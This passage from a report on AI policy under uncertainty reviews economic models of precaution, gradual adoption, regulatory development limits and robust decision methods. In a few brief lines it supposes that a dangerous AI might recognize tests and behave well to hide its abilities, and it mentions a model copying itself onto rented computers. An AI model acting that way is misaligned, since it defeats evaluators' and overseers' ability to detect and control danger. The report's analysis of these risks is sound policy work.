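So far the choice has been between acting now and waiting, but often it is how much of a possibly harmful product to use while research continues. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked whether the prospect of better research should make society use less of the product now.

The model has two periods. People enjoy a product in both, but it may be toxic, and the damage in the second period depends on how much they have used in total. Two societies face the same risk and differ only in how much they expect to learn before the second period. If the society that expects to learn more uses less in the first period, the model supports the precautionary principle.

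The answer depends on two properties of the utility function v. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how much people dislike risk. *Prudence*, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly a riskier future makes them save. Better information reduces early use only if

P ≥ 2A

With constant relative risk aversion η, A is η/c and P is (η + 1)/c, where c is consumption. The condition then becomes η + 1 ≥ 2η, which holds when η is at most 1. When η is exactly 1, better information has no effect on early use.

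This necessary condition is also sufficient if the utility function belongs to a standard family that includes constant relative risk aversion, if the risk is small, or if the damage can take only two values. Outside that family, if the risk can take any form, better information may either raise or lower early use, so the prospect of learning more does not always justify more caution.

The condition comes from two opposing effects. A society that expects to learn expects to manage the risk better later, so it feels richer and worries less about the damage it is leaving for the future. But it will also use much more of the product after good news than after bad news, which makes its future welfare more variable. A prudent society prepares for this by using less now. The prospect of learning increases caution only if the second effect is stronger.

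The next table reworks a numerical example from the paper. People have 100 units of other consumption in each period. Each unit of the product causes damage worth either 0.8 or 1.15 units, with equal probability, and 90% of the amount used early is still harmful later. Research would change the chance of the higher damage from 50% to either 30% or 70%.

| η | Early use if no research is coming | Early use if research is coming |
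|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

(For the 2.3 in the first row, the paper's text gives 4, which does not seem to follow from its own formulas.)

The table assumes that society can remove the harmful stock later. If it can't, irreversibility adds to the reason for holding back when η = 0.5, and early use falls below 2. When η = 2, the two effects conflict, and better research can raise or lower early use.

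Jones treats η of 1 or more as the relevant range for AI, and Weitzman's examples used 2. A planner with those preferences can't assume that the prospect of future research justifies restraint today. Gollier and colleagues suggest the condition may explain why Nordhaus and others found that learning had little effect on climate policy. Many of those models used logarithmic utility, where η is 1 and the two effects cancel.

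Precautions can be irreversible too. Gollier and colleagues cite work by Charles Kolstad in which society can't undo its spending on pollution control if the danger turns out to be small. Deaths during an AI pause would also be irreversible. A later survey by Gollier and Treich, *Option Value and Precaution*, concludes that the economic case for acting early is weak because of these competing effects. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* is more favorable, finding that irreversibility justifies flexibility in more cases than economists had recognized, though not when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

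The condition on η applies best to harms that, unlike extinction, build up with use and can be offset later by cutting back. In the three-policy example, the payoffs already include risk aversion, and the warning's value of 12.55 units does not depend on a further condition about prudence. So Gollier and colleagues' result does not refute the case for waiting before a single irreversible step, but it weakens any general claim that uncertainty about AI justifies using less of it.

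### Acemoglu and Lensman: adopting AI gradually

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the older argument to AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some sectors won't be able to switch back. They give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to remove large language models even after discovering that the models harm learning.

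The planner is neutral toward risk, so none of the caution comes from a dislike of gambles. If the potential damage exceeds the technology's output, a sector should switch when

this year's gain > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being stuck × lasting loss if stuck

The chance of disaster falls with each year that passes without one. In one illustration, the technology has a 20% chance of being harmful, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the chance that it is still coming is about 8%. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and damage would be one to five times a sector's output.

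The best policy is to adopt slowly at first and then faster. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. By this report's own calculation from the model's formula, the first sectors should switch after about 18 years with 2.6% growth and 9 years with 3.8%.

A better technology can take longer to spread, for two reasons. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, and faster growth puts more of the total benefit far in the future, so a short delay gives up relatively little of it. If the damage is smaller than a sector's output, the result reverses and faster growth speeds up adoption.

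The model also requires the growth rate to stay below the discount rate, which is 4% in the illustration, so applying it to the 10% growth that Jones considers would require a much higher discount rate. And it leaves out the lives that might be lost if delay slows medical progress, which would matter a good deal over 40 years.

Acemoglu and Lensman expect companies to adopt AI too quickly, because companies bear only part of the harm they cause. They suggest taxing its use or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough. Both policies require regulators to know roughly where AI could do the most damage.

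The most questionable assumption is that society learns at the same speed however little it uses the technology. In the slower case, no sector uses it for 18 years, yet the estimated chance of disaster falls from 20% to about 9%. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread. That may be true of fake images or hacking tools, but if the danger comes from a system that nobody has built, 18 years without a disaster are not evidence that the system would be safe. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach society something, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors.

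### Gans: learning from use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes the opposite assumption. In its two-period model, wider use makes people more likely to discover any harm. If AI is harmful and half the economy uses it, the chance of finding out before the second period is 50%. If no one uses it, no harm can be discovered. Gans compares this with *lab learning*, in which the chance of discovery does not depend on how much people use AI.

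This table shows how much of the economy should adopt AI in the first period. Full use yields a benefit of 1 unit per period. If AI is harmful, it also does 5 units of damage, for a net loss of 4. The planner values the second period at 90% of the first. Lab research has a 50% chance of finding any harm. The figures are illustrative. They come directly from Gans's payoffs rather than from the formulas in the 2024 draft, some of which contain algebra errors.

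| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Lab learning, irreversible use | Learning from use, irreversible | Learning from use, reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | All | All | All |
| 18% | All | None | 58% | All |
| 22% | None | None | 44% | All |
| 30% | None | None | None | All |

At 18%, a planner who expects no news adopts AI everywhere, because the average benefit is positive. If adoption is permanent and a lab might find out whether AI is harmful, the planner waits for the result. But if the only way to find out is to use AI, the planner adopts it in a little over half the economy, which gives a fair chance of discovering harm without committing everyone.

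At 22% and 30%, AI loses money on average in the first period. If adoption is reversible, accepting this loss is still worthwhile to find out whether AI will be safe in the second period. If adoption is permanent, a partial trial is worthwhile at 22% but not at 30%. Irreversibility therefore makes the optimistic planner more careful, and the need to learn from use makes a moderately pessimistic planner more willing to try AI.

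Both models use expected utility, and in both, the planner becomes more optimistic when no harm appears. They reach different conclusions about adoption mainly because the planner learns from the passage of time in Acemoglu and Lensman's model and from use of the technology in Gans's. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines the two kinds of learning. It finds that a cap on how fast a technology can scale up, adjusted as evidence arrives, gives the best worst-case guarantee to a regulator who doesn't know how the learning works.

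Gans is thinking of job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and notes that much of the worry about catastrophe concerns AI more advanced than today's. The planner in the model sees the harm in the first period and chooses again in the second, so the argument for using AI extends to a catastrophic risk only if smaller failures come first and resemble the large one.

### What a pause would teach

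An OECD chapter on cost–benefit analysis lists an opportunity to gather new information as a separate requirement for quasi-option value, along with uncertainty and irreversibility. In this section's first calculation, the government learned the whole truth for 5 units. It would learn much less from an actual pause.

The highly informative question described earlier gives a rough idea of how much less partial information is worth than the truth. Its answer would move a worried participant from 25% to either 6.2% or 29.7%. With the three-policy payoffs, seeing that answer before choosing is worth only about 1.1 units to this person, by a calculation added here, compared with 17.5 for the truth. It is worth nothing to the skeptic, whose choice it would not change. If this answer were all they learned by waiting, a wait that lowers the payoff by 5 units would be a mistake for both of them.

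A pause might achieve more by making AI safer than by revealing how dangerous it is. At p = 12.55%, a planner who intends to continue afterwards should accept losing 5 units to a delay if it lowers p to 8.7% or less. To lower p, safety researchers have to find methods that work on the systems companies will build next, but they don't have to settle the debate between the two groups.

Gan compares pausing early with pausing later for the same length of time. Waiting can help because stronger models may make safety researchers more productive, and what they learn has less time to become outdated. But development continues without the extra protection until the pause begins, and the pause itself may be more hazardous when models are stronger. In Gan's main scenario, where research productivity is constant and old lessons still apply to new models, pausing early is best. A later pause can be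 better only if stronger models improve the research and early lessons would have become outdated.

The kind of danger also determines what researchers can study during a pause. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when a product behaves the same way in the lab as in the world, as many drugs and building materials do. They work less well when people change their behavior in response to the product. A school can test whether a chatbot gives correct answers, but a short test can't show whether students will lose motivation over several years or find better ways to learn. Stopping deployment would prevent researchers from gathering evidence on questions like these.

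For loss of control, the reverse may be true. A full release could be catastrophic, so researchers would want to look for warning signs in contained systems first. But as noted earlier, a dangerous system might recognize a test and behave well. If researchers can't tell a safe system from one that is hiding its abilities, a longer pause adds little unless they spend it developing better tests.

These differences favor a selective halt over a general one. A government could stop companies from training or releasing stronger models while letting researchers and ordinary users keep using existing ones. Society would keep learning how AI affects jobs, schools and misinformation, and researchers would have time to study existing models, though they would still learn little about any danger that appears only in stronger ones. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026)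 proposes choosing between immediate release and a restricted trial for each new system, then using the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw it.

Withdrawal is useful only if there is something better to switch to. Gans points out that military priorities shaped the choice of nuclear reactor designs, and that the industry then kept those designs even though others might have been safer. AI companies could likewise discover a serious flaw in an approach after years of work on it and have no developed alternative. A government that pauses to learn therefore has a reason to fund other approaches at the same time. Otherwise, researchers might find clear evidence of danger while the government still has only the three policies it had before.

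## Setting limits for developers who know more than the regulator

Restricted trials help a government only if it learns the results. The company that builds an AI system usually learns more about it than a regulator does, and may be willing to accept more risk. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) asked how a government should regulate such a company without knowing what it has learned or will learn. In a version revised in November 2025, they recommend a hard limit on development that the regulator moves as its own evidence changes, with no tax or subsidy on progress below the limit.

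### A firm that learns in private

In the model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and a firm decides how far to develop it. Further development increases the benefit or harm and is irreversible. The regulator and the firm start with the same probability of harm. Both learn as development proceeds, but the firm sees everything the regulator sees and perhaps more. For example, it may have extra test results or get the same news sooner. The regulator cannot put probabilities on these possibilities.

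The firm is also less averse to risk than society. If v is society's payoff, the firm's payoff is

u = g(v)

where g is increasing and convex, which makes large gains more attractive to the firm relative to losses. This could happen because the firm escapes part of the harm it causes, because it keeps an outsized share of the gains, or because it is racing other firms.

The regulator applies maxmin reasoning to the firm's knowledge rather than to p. It seeks the policy with the highest guaranteed payoff, which is society's lowest expected payoff across every way the firm might learn. In a stricter version, the regulator also allows for every g.

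The three-policy example fits the model if Pause means no development, Staged is the first step and Continue is the second. Suppose the firm shares society's gains in full but suffers only half of its losses. Measured against Pause, the payoffs are:

| | Society, if AI is safe | Society, if dangerous | Firm, if AI is safe | Firm, if dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | +20 | −40 | +20 | −20 |
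| Continue | +30 | −100 | +30 | −50 |

Society's thresholds for Staged and Continue are still 33% and 14.3%, while the firm's are 50% and 25%. If p starts at 30%, the firm and society both prefer Staged, and a regulator might conclude that no rule is necessary.

### Why the policy has no tax below the limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo set the limit at the level the regulator would choose if it controlled development itself and had only its own information. In the example, that level is Staged, which is worth 102.

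No policy can guarantee more than 102, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. If the firm does know more, it may still go to the limit, and society is no worse off than if the firm had known nothing. If it stops early, the news was bad enough to stop a firm less cautious than society, so society would have wanted to stop too. The firm's private knowledge can therefore raise society's expected payoff but never lower it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove this for every learning process the model allows, including those with sudden jumps in belief.

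For example, suppose a private laboratory test exposes a quarter of dangerous systems before Staged begins. The firm pauses when the test finds danger, and society's expected payoff rises from 102 to 105. But a 10-unit tax on starting Staged would make the firm pause at any p above 25%. At 30%, society would get 100 instead of 102.

The first draft of *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) combined the hard limit with a fixed tax. The firm pays the same tax however far it goes, so once it has started, the tax doesn't affect when it stops.

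### Why the limit ignores the firm's optimism

Once the firm reaches Staged, it may ask to go further because its tests have gone well. By then p may have fallen to 5%, which is low enough for both the firm and society, or only to 24%, which is low enough for the firm alone. The regulator can't tell these cases apart, and asking the firm would not raise the guaranteed payoff, so the hard limit stops the firm in both cases.

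The next table shows what can happen without a limit. If a trial under Staged would expose a share d of dangerous systems and nothing goes wrong, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of danger to

p(1 − d)/(1 − pd)

Any danger becomes apparent only after Staged has begun, so society still gets 60 in that case. The figures are this report's own illustration.

| Share of dangerous systems exposed | p if nothing goes wrong | Society's payoff without a limit | With a limit at Staged |
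|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 102 | 102 |
| 25% | 24.3% | 95.5 | 102 |
| 50% | 17.6% | 100 | 102 |
| 75% | 9.7% | 104.5 | 102 |
| 100% | 0% | 109 | 102 |

A trial that exposes a quarter of dangerous systems is worse for society than one that exposes none. When the firm sees no failures, it correctly concludes that AI is less likely to be dangerous and switches to Continue. But three-quarters of dangerous systems pass the trial, and society bears the full harm of releasing them. The worst possible trial exposes 22%, just enough for a firm that has seen no failures to go ahead, and lowers society's payoff to 95. Society gains from letting the firm act on a trial only if it exposes more than 61% of dangerous systems.

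Koh and Sanguanmoo call this pattern *weak optimism* and prove that it is the worst way for a firm to learn when no limit exists. At each of many steps, the firm either receives conclusive bad news or becomes just confident enough to take the next step. It always develops a safe technology fully, so society's losses come entirely from developing harmful ones too far.

They think this is a natural way to learn about pandemics, financial crashes and AI disasters, which are rare and give little warning. They quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing that the best way to make AI safe is to release it gradually and learn from experience. The table supports Altman if gradual release exposes most dangerous systems. If dangerous systems can hide their abilities, gradual release may expose a much smaller share of them.

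### How a small difference in risk attitude becomes an unlimited loss

The losses in the table are small because Continue can lose at most 100 units more than Pause. Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider a technology with no such cap. In the simplest case, developing it to scale X multiplies everyone's consumption by X if it is safe and divides it by X if it is dangerous.

Society and the firm both have constant relative risk aversion, the form Weitzman used, with η = 2 for society and a lower value for the firm. With no more to learn, someone with risk aversion η would develop the technology to scale X only if the odds of danger were no higher than

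X^(−2(η − 1))

To reach a scale of 1,000, society would accept at most a one-in-a-million chance of danger. A firm with η = 1.6 would accept about one in 4,000, and a firm with η = 1.4 about one in 250.

Under weak optimism, the firm's odds of danger fall exactly along this line as X rises. The chance of a disaster that divides consumption by more than X therefore also falls as X^(−2(η − 1)), which is a Pareto tail. Its index is 1.2 for the first firm and 0.8 for the second. When society's η is 2, its loss is proportional to X, so its expected loss is finite with an index of 1.2 and infinite with 0.8. The threshold between the two cases is a firm with η = 1.5.

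The next table, calculated from the model's formulas, assumes even initial odds of danger. It shows the guaranteed level of consumption, as a share of today's, that would be as good for society as letting the firm proceed in the worst case.

| Largest scale the technology can reach | Firm with η = 1.6 | Firm with η = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42% | 13% |
| 1 million | 35% | 2.7% |
| 1 billion | 34% | 0.6% |

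At even odds, society would rather not develop the technology at all, and a limit there would guarantee 100% of today's consumption.

As with Weitzman's theorem, the infinite expected loss depends on a utility function with no lower limit. If utility had a floor, the firm's mistakes could still do great harm, but the expected loss would be finite. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that a planner who maximizes ordinary expected utility would impose a hard limit if the planner's beliefs about firms and their learning were broad enough. That result also depends on unlimited losses.

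The case for a limit is less clear-cut in the three-policy example. A regulator who thought all five trials in the earlier table equally likely would expect 102.2 without a limit and 102 with one. Koh and Sanguanmoo argue that a limit never sacrifices much, because a regulator who learns fast can loosen it, and one who learns slowly faces terrible losses without it. But if losses are bounded and only the firm learns, a limit can leave society noticeably worse off, as in the example, where society loses 7 units when the trial exposes every dangerous system.

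### Other policies with the same guarantee

Many other policies guarantee as much as the untaxed limit, including some that pay the firm to reach it. If the regulator paid the firm 25 units to start Staged, the firm would start even if it knew AI was dangerous, because the payment exceeds the 20 units it would lose. Society would still get 102 on average, but would miss the extra 3 units it could have gained from the private laboratory test.

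Koh and Sanguanmoo prove a general version of this. They consider a regulator who wants the best guarantee without knowing how the firm learns or how much risk it accepts, and who rules out policies that alternate between taxing and rewarding progress. The untaxed limit does at least as well as any other policy meeting these conditions for every kind of learning and every firm the model allows, and strictly better for some. They connect this to legal scholar Allen's complaint that financial regulators became cheerleaders for the products they had chosen to test. A regulator who publicly backs a product gives the firm another reason to ignore bad news about it.

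The untaxed limit also gives the regulator no clear reason to change the policy partway through. If the firm stops early, the regulator can infer that the news was bad and has no reason to offer better terms, so the firm gains nothing by stalling. If the firm reaches the limit, it may be only weakly optimistic, which justifies keeping the limit. A regulator who had promised a reward for reaching the limit would be tempted to withdraw it partway to see whether the firm would still continue. If development has a finite number of levels, the untaxed limit is the only policy with the strict guarantee that avoids such temptations.

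This kind of consistency means only that no alternative policy is at least as good in every case and better in some. The regulator may still prefer another policy if it thinks some cases are more likely than others. This criterion also leaves out lobbying and elections.

### What changes if the regulator knows how the firm learns

A regulator with more information could often do better with taxes. If the firm learns everything before it starts, a suitable tax schedule makes it choose what society would choose at every p. To set this schedule, the regulator needs to know how the firm's payoffs differ from society's, but not what the firm learned.

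In the example, total taxes of 6.7 units for Staged and 11.0 for Continue would give the firm the same thresholds as society. From a starting point of 30%, the taxes would also work whatever the firm learned during the trial, because it has only one decision left. If the trial exposes 75% of dangerous systems, society would get 104.5, compared with 102 under the fixed limit. If the trial exposes 25%, society would still get 102.

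But these taxes assume that the firm bears half of society's losses. If it bears only a tenth, it will pay the 11 units and move to Continue at once, at p = 30%, and society's payoff will fall to 91. The hard limit would still guarantee 102.

When development has many steps, the firm also values what the next step will teach it, so the right taxes depend on how it learns. Thomas Kruse and Philipp Strack earlier showed how to design these taxes if the regulator knows the learning process and the firm's current belief is enough to predict what it will learn next. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that the taxes are very sensitive to the details of that process. Acemoglu and Lensman, and Gans, also assumed that everyone knows the learning process.

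If the regulator must use taxes, steeply rising ones give a better guarantee. A constant-rate tax can correct the firm's choice at the starting p but still let the firm go too far once it becomes slightly more confident. This problem shrinks as the tax rises more steeply, and a hard limit is the extreme case.

### Whether the guarantee would hold for AI

The guarantee holds whatever the firm knows or wants, but only if the regulator has the right p. The limit would be at Continue, which is no restriction, if the regulator used the two expert groups' average of 12.55%, and at Staged if it used the worried group's 25%. So the regulator has to settle the dispute about p before it can set the limit. The 102 units are also an average, and at p = 30% society still has a 30% chance of getting only 60.

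The regulator also has to know how much harm each level of development could do. If Staged would yield less than about 53 units instead of 60 when AI is dangerous, the limit should be at Pause. A catastrophe during the trial could easily lower the yield by that much, and adjusting the limit later could not undo the harm.

Under Koh and Sanguanmoo's assumptions, a regulator can treat several competing firms as a single firm. In their model of a race, a disaster hurts every firm equally but each firm profits from its own progress, and all the firms go exactly as far as the one with the most to gain would go alone. But the model also assumes that firms share what they learn. Suppose instead that five firms run separate trials of a dangerous system and keep the results secret. If each trial has a one in four chance of exposing the danger, the chance that all five firms discover it is about one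 in 1,000. Without a limit, at least one firm would almost certainly go ahead.

To enforce a limit, a regulator needs something to measure. Financial regulators have capped the number of customers or the size of deposits, and American drug regulators let companies test on more people in each phase of a trial. For AI, governments have mostly used the computing power used to train a model. Computing power is easier to measure than danger, but better algorithms can make a model more capable with the same amount of it, so a fixed limit would gradually become looser.

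An unreliable limit can be worse than a pause. In the example where the trial exposes a quarter of dangerous systems, Pause is better than a limit at Staged if the limit has more than a 31% chance of failing. This assumes that the government could enforce a pause, which may be no easier than enforcing a limit.

A foreign rival is harder to fit into the model, which assumes that a firm that rejects the regulator's terms develops nothing. In practice, the firm might move abroad, or a foreign competitor might ignore the limit. If someone abroad moves to Continue at p = 30% whatever the government does, the world gets 91 units and the domestic limit adds nothing. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave international coordination to later work.

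Their follow-up paper, *Technology Speed Limits*, argues for limiting speed as well as scale, because time lets governments write rules and researchers make AI safer. In one version, a dangerous technology can become safe over time, but less readily at larger scales, and a moving cap is still the best policy. Koh and Sanguanmoo also judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments now looks premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm. How strongly the absence of harm supports that judgment depends on how many dangerous systems would have failed visibly by now.

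Existing American laws do more to inform regulators than to set limits. State laws in California, New York and Illinois center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would let a federal regulator block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Such a rule could hold a company's deployment at a fixed level, but it would apply only after the company had trained the model.

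Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House task force has given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Auditors who report to the government would give it better evidence for changing a limit. In the example, seeing the trial's result is worth 7 units to the regulator if the trial exposes every dangerous system. It is worth nothing if the trial exposes fewer than 61% of them, because the regulator would keep the limit at Staged whatever the result.

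## Looking for policies that do acceptably in many scenarios

Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator has to settle on a value of p before setting a limit. A government that can't do this could look for a policy that is good enough for almost any value of p, instead of the best policy. It would set a minimum acceptable result, test each policy in many scenarios, and choose the one that meets the minimum in the most scenarios. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, call this *robust satisficing* and recommend it when trying to maximize expected utility would be self-deception. The economist Herbert Simon earlier used "satisficing" for a search that stops at the first option that is good enough.

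### Setting a minimum and counting the passes

Suppose the government wants an expected payoff of at least 95 units, considers every p from 0 to 50%, and assumes for now that delay is not dangerous. Continue is worth 130 − 130p, so it meets that minimum until p reaches about 27%. Staged meets it until p reaches about 42%. Pause is always worth 100, so it meets the minimum at every p and the government chooses it.

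If the government instead requires at least 105 units, Continue meets that minimum up to about 19%, Staged meets it up to 25%, and Pause never does, so the government chooses Staged. This table shows the results for some other minimums.

| Minimum payoff | Continue passes up to | Staged passes up to | Pause passes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 31% | 50% | always | Staged or Pause |
| 95 | 27% | 42% | always | Pause |
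| 101 | 22% | 32% | never | Staged |
| 105 | 19% | 25% | never | Staged |
| 115 | 12% | 8% | never | Continue |

The government never had to specify how likely any value of p was, but its ranking of the policies now depends on the minimum it chooses. Raising the minimum from 100 to 101 moves Pause from first place to last. One natural minimum is the welfare people would have without advanced AI, but Pause yields exactly that, 100 units, so it would pass by definition.

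The method also ignores how far a policy is above or below the minimum. At p = 0, Continue's 130 units count for no more than Pause's 100. At p = 50%, with a minimum of 95, Staged falls 5 units short and Continue falls 30 units short, but both count equally as failures.

### Searching for the conditions of failure

Around the turn of the century, researchers at RAND, an American research organization, built a planning method on this idea and called it *robust decision making*. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe four steps:

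1. The people involved in a decision agree on their goals, the available policies and the main uncertainties.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time, to see how each policy performs.
3. They search the results for the combinations of conditions under which a policy fails.
4. The decision makers consider whether protecting a policy against those conditions is worth the cost. They then revise the policies and repeat the process until they settle on one.

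Analysts using this method start with a policy and look for what would make it fail, rather than choosing a policy to suit a forecast, as most policy analysis does.

RAND used this approach to test a 25-year plan by a water agency in Southern California. The agency counted the plan as a failure if costs were at least 20% above its best estimate, which happened in about 120 of 200 scenarios. Costs were that high only when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, less of the rain reached underground reserves, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. Reviewing the same plan every five years, and correcting it if shortages looked likely, cut the failures to about 30. The agency adopted the reviews along with more recycling and storage, which left 25 failures.

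In the three-policy example, simple algebra shows where each policy fails. If a policy must be worth at least 95, Continue fails when p is above 27% and Staged when it is above 42%. Pause never fails if delay is harmless, so an analyst should also test cases where delay does harm. Let r again be the probability that halting AI leads to catastrophe. Pause is then worth 100 − 100r and fails when r is above 5%. Staged is worth 120 − 60p − 10r, so the highest p at which it passes falls from about 42% to 40% as r rises from 0 to 10%. If r can be anything in that range and the scenarios are evenly spaced, Staged passes in about 82% of them, Continue in 54% and Pause in 50%, so the government now chooses Staged.

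The search can also help improve a policy. Staged fails at high values of p because it yields only 60 units if AI is dangerous. If better tests raised that to 72, Staged would pass in all of these scenarios. The government could therefore work on improving the tests without first settling whether p is 30% or 45%.

Sometimes the search shows that a dispute depends largely on a single assumption. In 2007, the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government agencies had concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 uncertain quantities and found that two mattered most: the chance of a very large attack, and how much Congress would later pay property owners who had no insurance. The agencies had assumed that Congress would pay these owners nothing. Lempert and colleagues report that almost any other assumption would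 have reversed the agencies' conclusion.

### Approval voting among probabilities

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) gives a qualified defense of robust satisficing. It starts from the problem that a policy can be best under a planner's best guess and still be disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. Maxmin expected utility protects against this but ignores all the moderate forecasts. Mogensen and Thorstad would consider all the probabilities the evidence allows and judge each policy by the share of them under which it is acceptable.

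They then ask why the committee should vote for acceptable policies rather than the best one. An older rule, Starr's domain criterion, counts the share of probabilities under which each policy is best, like an election in which each voter picks one candidate. For values of p between 0 and 50%, Staged is best for 38% of them, Pause for 33% and Continue for 29%, so Staged wins.

But suppose the government considers two versions of Staged, with slightly different tests, and each is best for half of the values that Staged used to win. Each version gets 19%, and Pause wins because the vote for Staged has split. In *approval voting*, people can vote for every candidate they find acceptable. With a minimum of 105, both versions of Staged pass up to a p of about 25%, so both still beat Continue and Pause. Since officials can always divide a policy into variants, a rule that isn't affected by such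 splitting has an advantage.

This advantage exists only if the minimum is fixed. RAND's analysts usually call a policy acceptable if its regret is small, which makes the result depend on the list of options, as under minimax regret. Mogensen and Thorstad also think a relative standard is wrong for catastrophes. If the Earth became uninhabitable and nothing could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret and so count as acceptable.

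They acknowledge that their defense has limits. Approval voting may be better than voting for a single favorite, but some other voting method may be better than both, and they consider this the strongest obstacle to justifying the rule. The rule also has no track record, because the long-term policies that planners have chosen with it have not had time to succeed or fail.

### Hidden probabilities

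Counting the scenarios in which a policy does acceptably may implicitly reintroduce probabilities. A planner who gives every scenario equal weight makes the same choices as an expected-utility planner who thinks the scenarios are equally likely and assigns a utility of 1 to every acceptable result and 0 to every other result.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply. If the evidence supports only a range for p, no single value in the range is the true one, so the share of values for which a policy does acceptably isn't the chance that it will do acceptably. They admit that this fits poorly with the RAND literature, which often describes probabilities as unknown and so implies that true ones exist. The reply also fails if the scenarios are possible futures instead of possible probabilities, because exactly one future will happen.

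How much this matters depends on the problem. When only p was uncertain and the minimum was 95, Staged passed wherever Continue did, and Pause passed wherever Staged did, so no set of weights could have put Continue ahead of Staged or Staged ahead of Pause. Once r is uncertain too, Pause and Staged fail under different conditions, and the winner depends on which scenarios the analyst includes. If r goes no higher than 5%, Pause passes in every scenario and wins again.

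The rule can also fail to narrow the choice of policies when the list of scenarios is short. Over the experts' range of 0.1% to 25%, all three policies meet the minimum of 95. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that planners could treat the minimum as a necessary condition and choose among the acceptable policies on other grounds. A government could use expected utility to make that choice, but it would still need a probability.

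For these reasons, it is more useful to know the conditions under which a policy fails than the number of scenarios in which it passes. The finding "Pause fails if r is above 5%" holds however many scenarios the analyst ran, and people who disagree about r can still agree on it.

### Preparing for AI without a forecast

Researchers have started to apply these methods to AI, mostly to decide what governments should prepare for rather than how fast companies should develop it. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) ask what a government would need to be able to do in an AI emergency, such as shutting down a model that has copied itself onto rented computers. They compiled 28 scenarios covering loss of control, seizures of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. To avoid collecting only familiar scenarios, they combined features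 such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether a human approves the decisive action.

A pilot study rated 13 of 65 government capabilities and ranked them under five decision rules. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. If that result holds up, a government could begin preparing before it agrees on how cautious to be.

However, the rules agree partly because four of the five set the same standard of effectiveness, which a moderately effective capability can meet. Those four differ only in their other conditions, such as limited side effects or the lack of a substitute. The fifth sets a higher minimum, requiring a capability to change the course of a crisis, and this changes the ranking, as it did in the three-policy example. Under the fifth rule, mobilizing institutions qualifies in just 4% of scenarios, while containing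 a deployed model leads with 32%.

Mengesha and colleagues themselves rated the capabilities, and they treat the results as tentative. They also concede that when nobody assigns weights to scenarios, the mix of scenarios in the library determines how much each kind counts. American emergency planners once used a list of 15 scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was skewed toward terrorism.

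The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) also argues for planning around scenarios. It advises governments to prepare for human-level AI the way defense planners prepare for a possible war, without first agreeing on its probability. It also advises them to decide in advance which developments would make them revise their plans, such as AI completing without human help software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. The report warns that if human-level AI is only one to four years away, much of this preparation may come too late.

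### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, make the most developed proposal of this kind in *Radical Optionality*. They argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly building the ability to regulate well later. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark presented the idea in his newsletter as a third way between regulating and not regulating (Clark 2026, *Import AI 456*).

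Winter and Bullock want governments to start on these measures now:

- requiring developers to report sensitive safety information to the government and publish the rest, with outside audits to follow
- protecting employees who report serious dangers, even if their company has broken no law
- paying for more government testing of advanced models
- setting security standards to stop foreign governments from stealing models
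- hiring more technical experts than current rules require, perhaps with a reserve corps for emergencies

They would also let agencies update legal definitions. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months of the bill's passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

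They would postpone licensing that requires developers to prove a model is safe, and they oppose bans on AI research. They would also have Congress wait to override state AI laws until it has decided on federal rules. They leave expanded emergency powers off their list because a government could abuse those powers.

The proposal is "radical" because Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost without limit on such measures. They argue that even a 95% chance of wasting the money would be acceptable given what is at stake. That is an expected-value argument with a guessed probability, which is awkward in a proposal meant to reduce reliance on predictions. It also doesn't help governments divide a budget between AI and other possible catastrophes.

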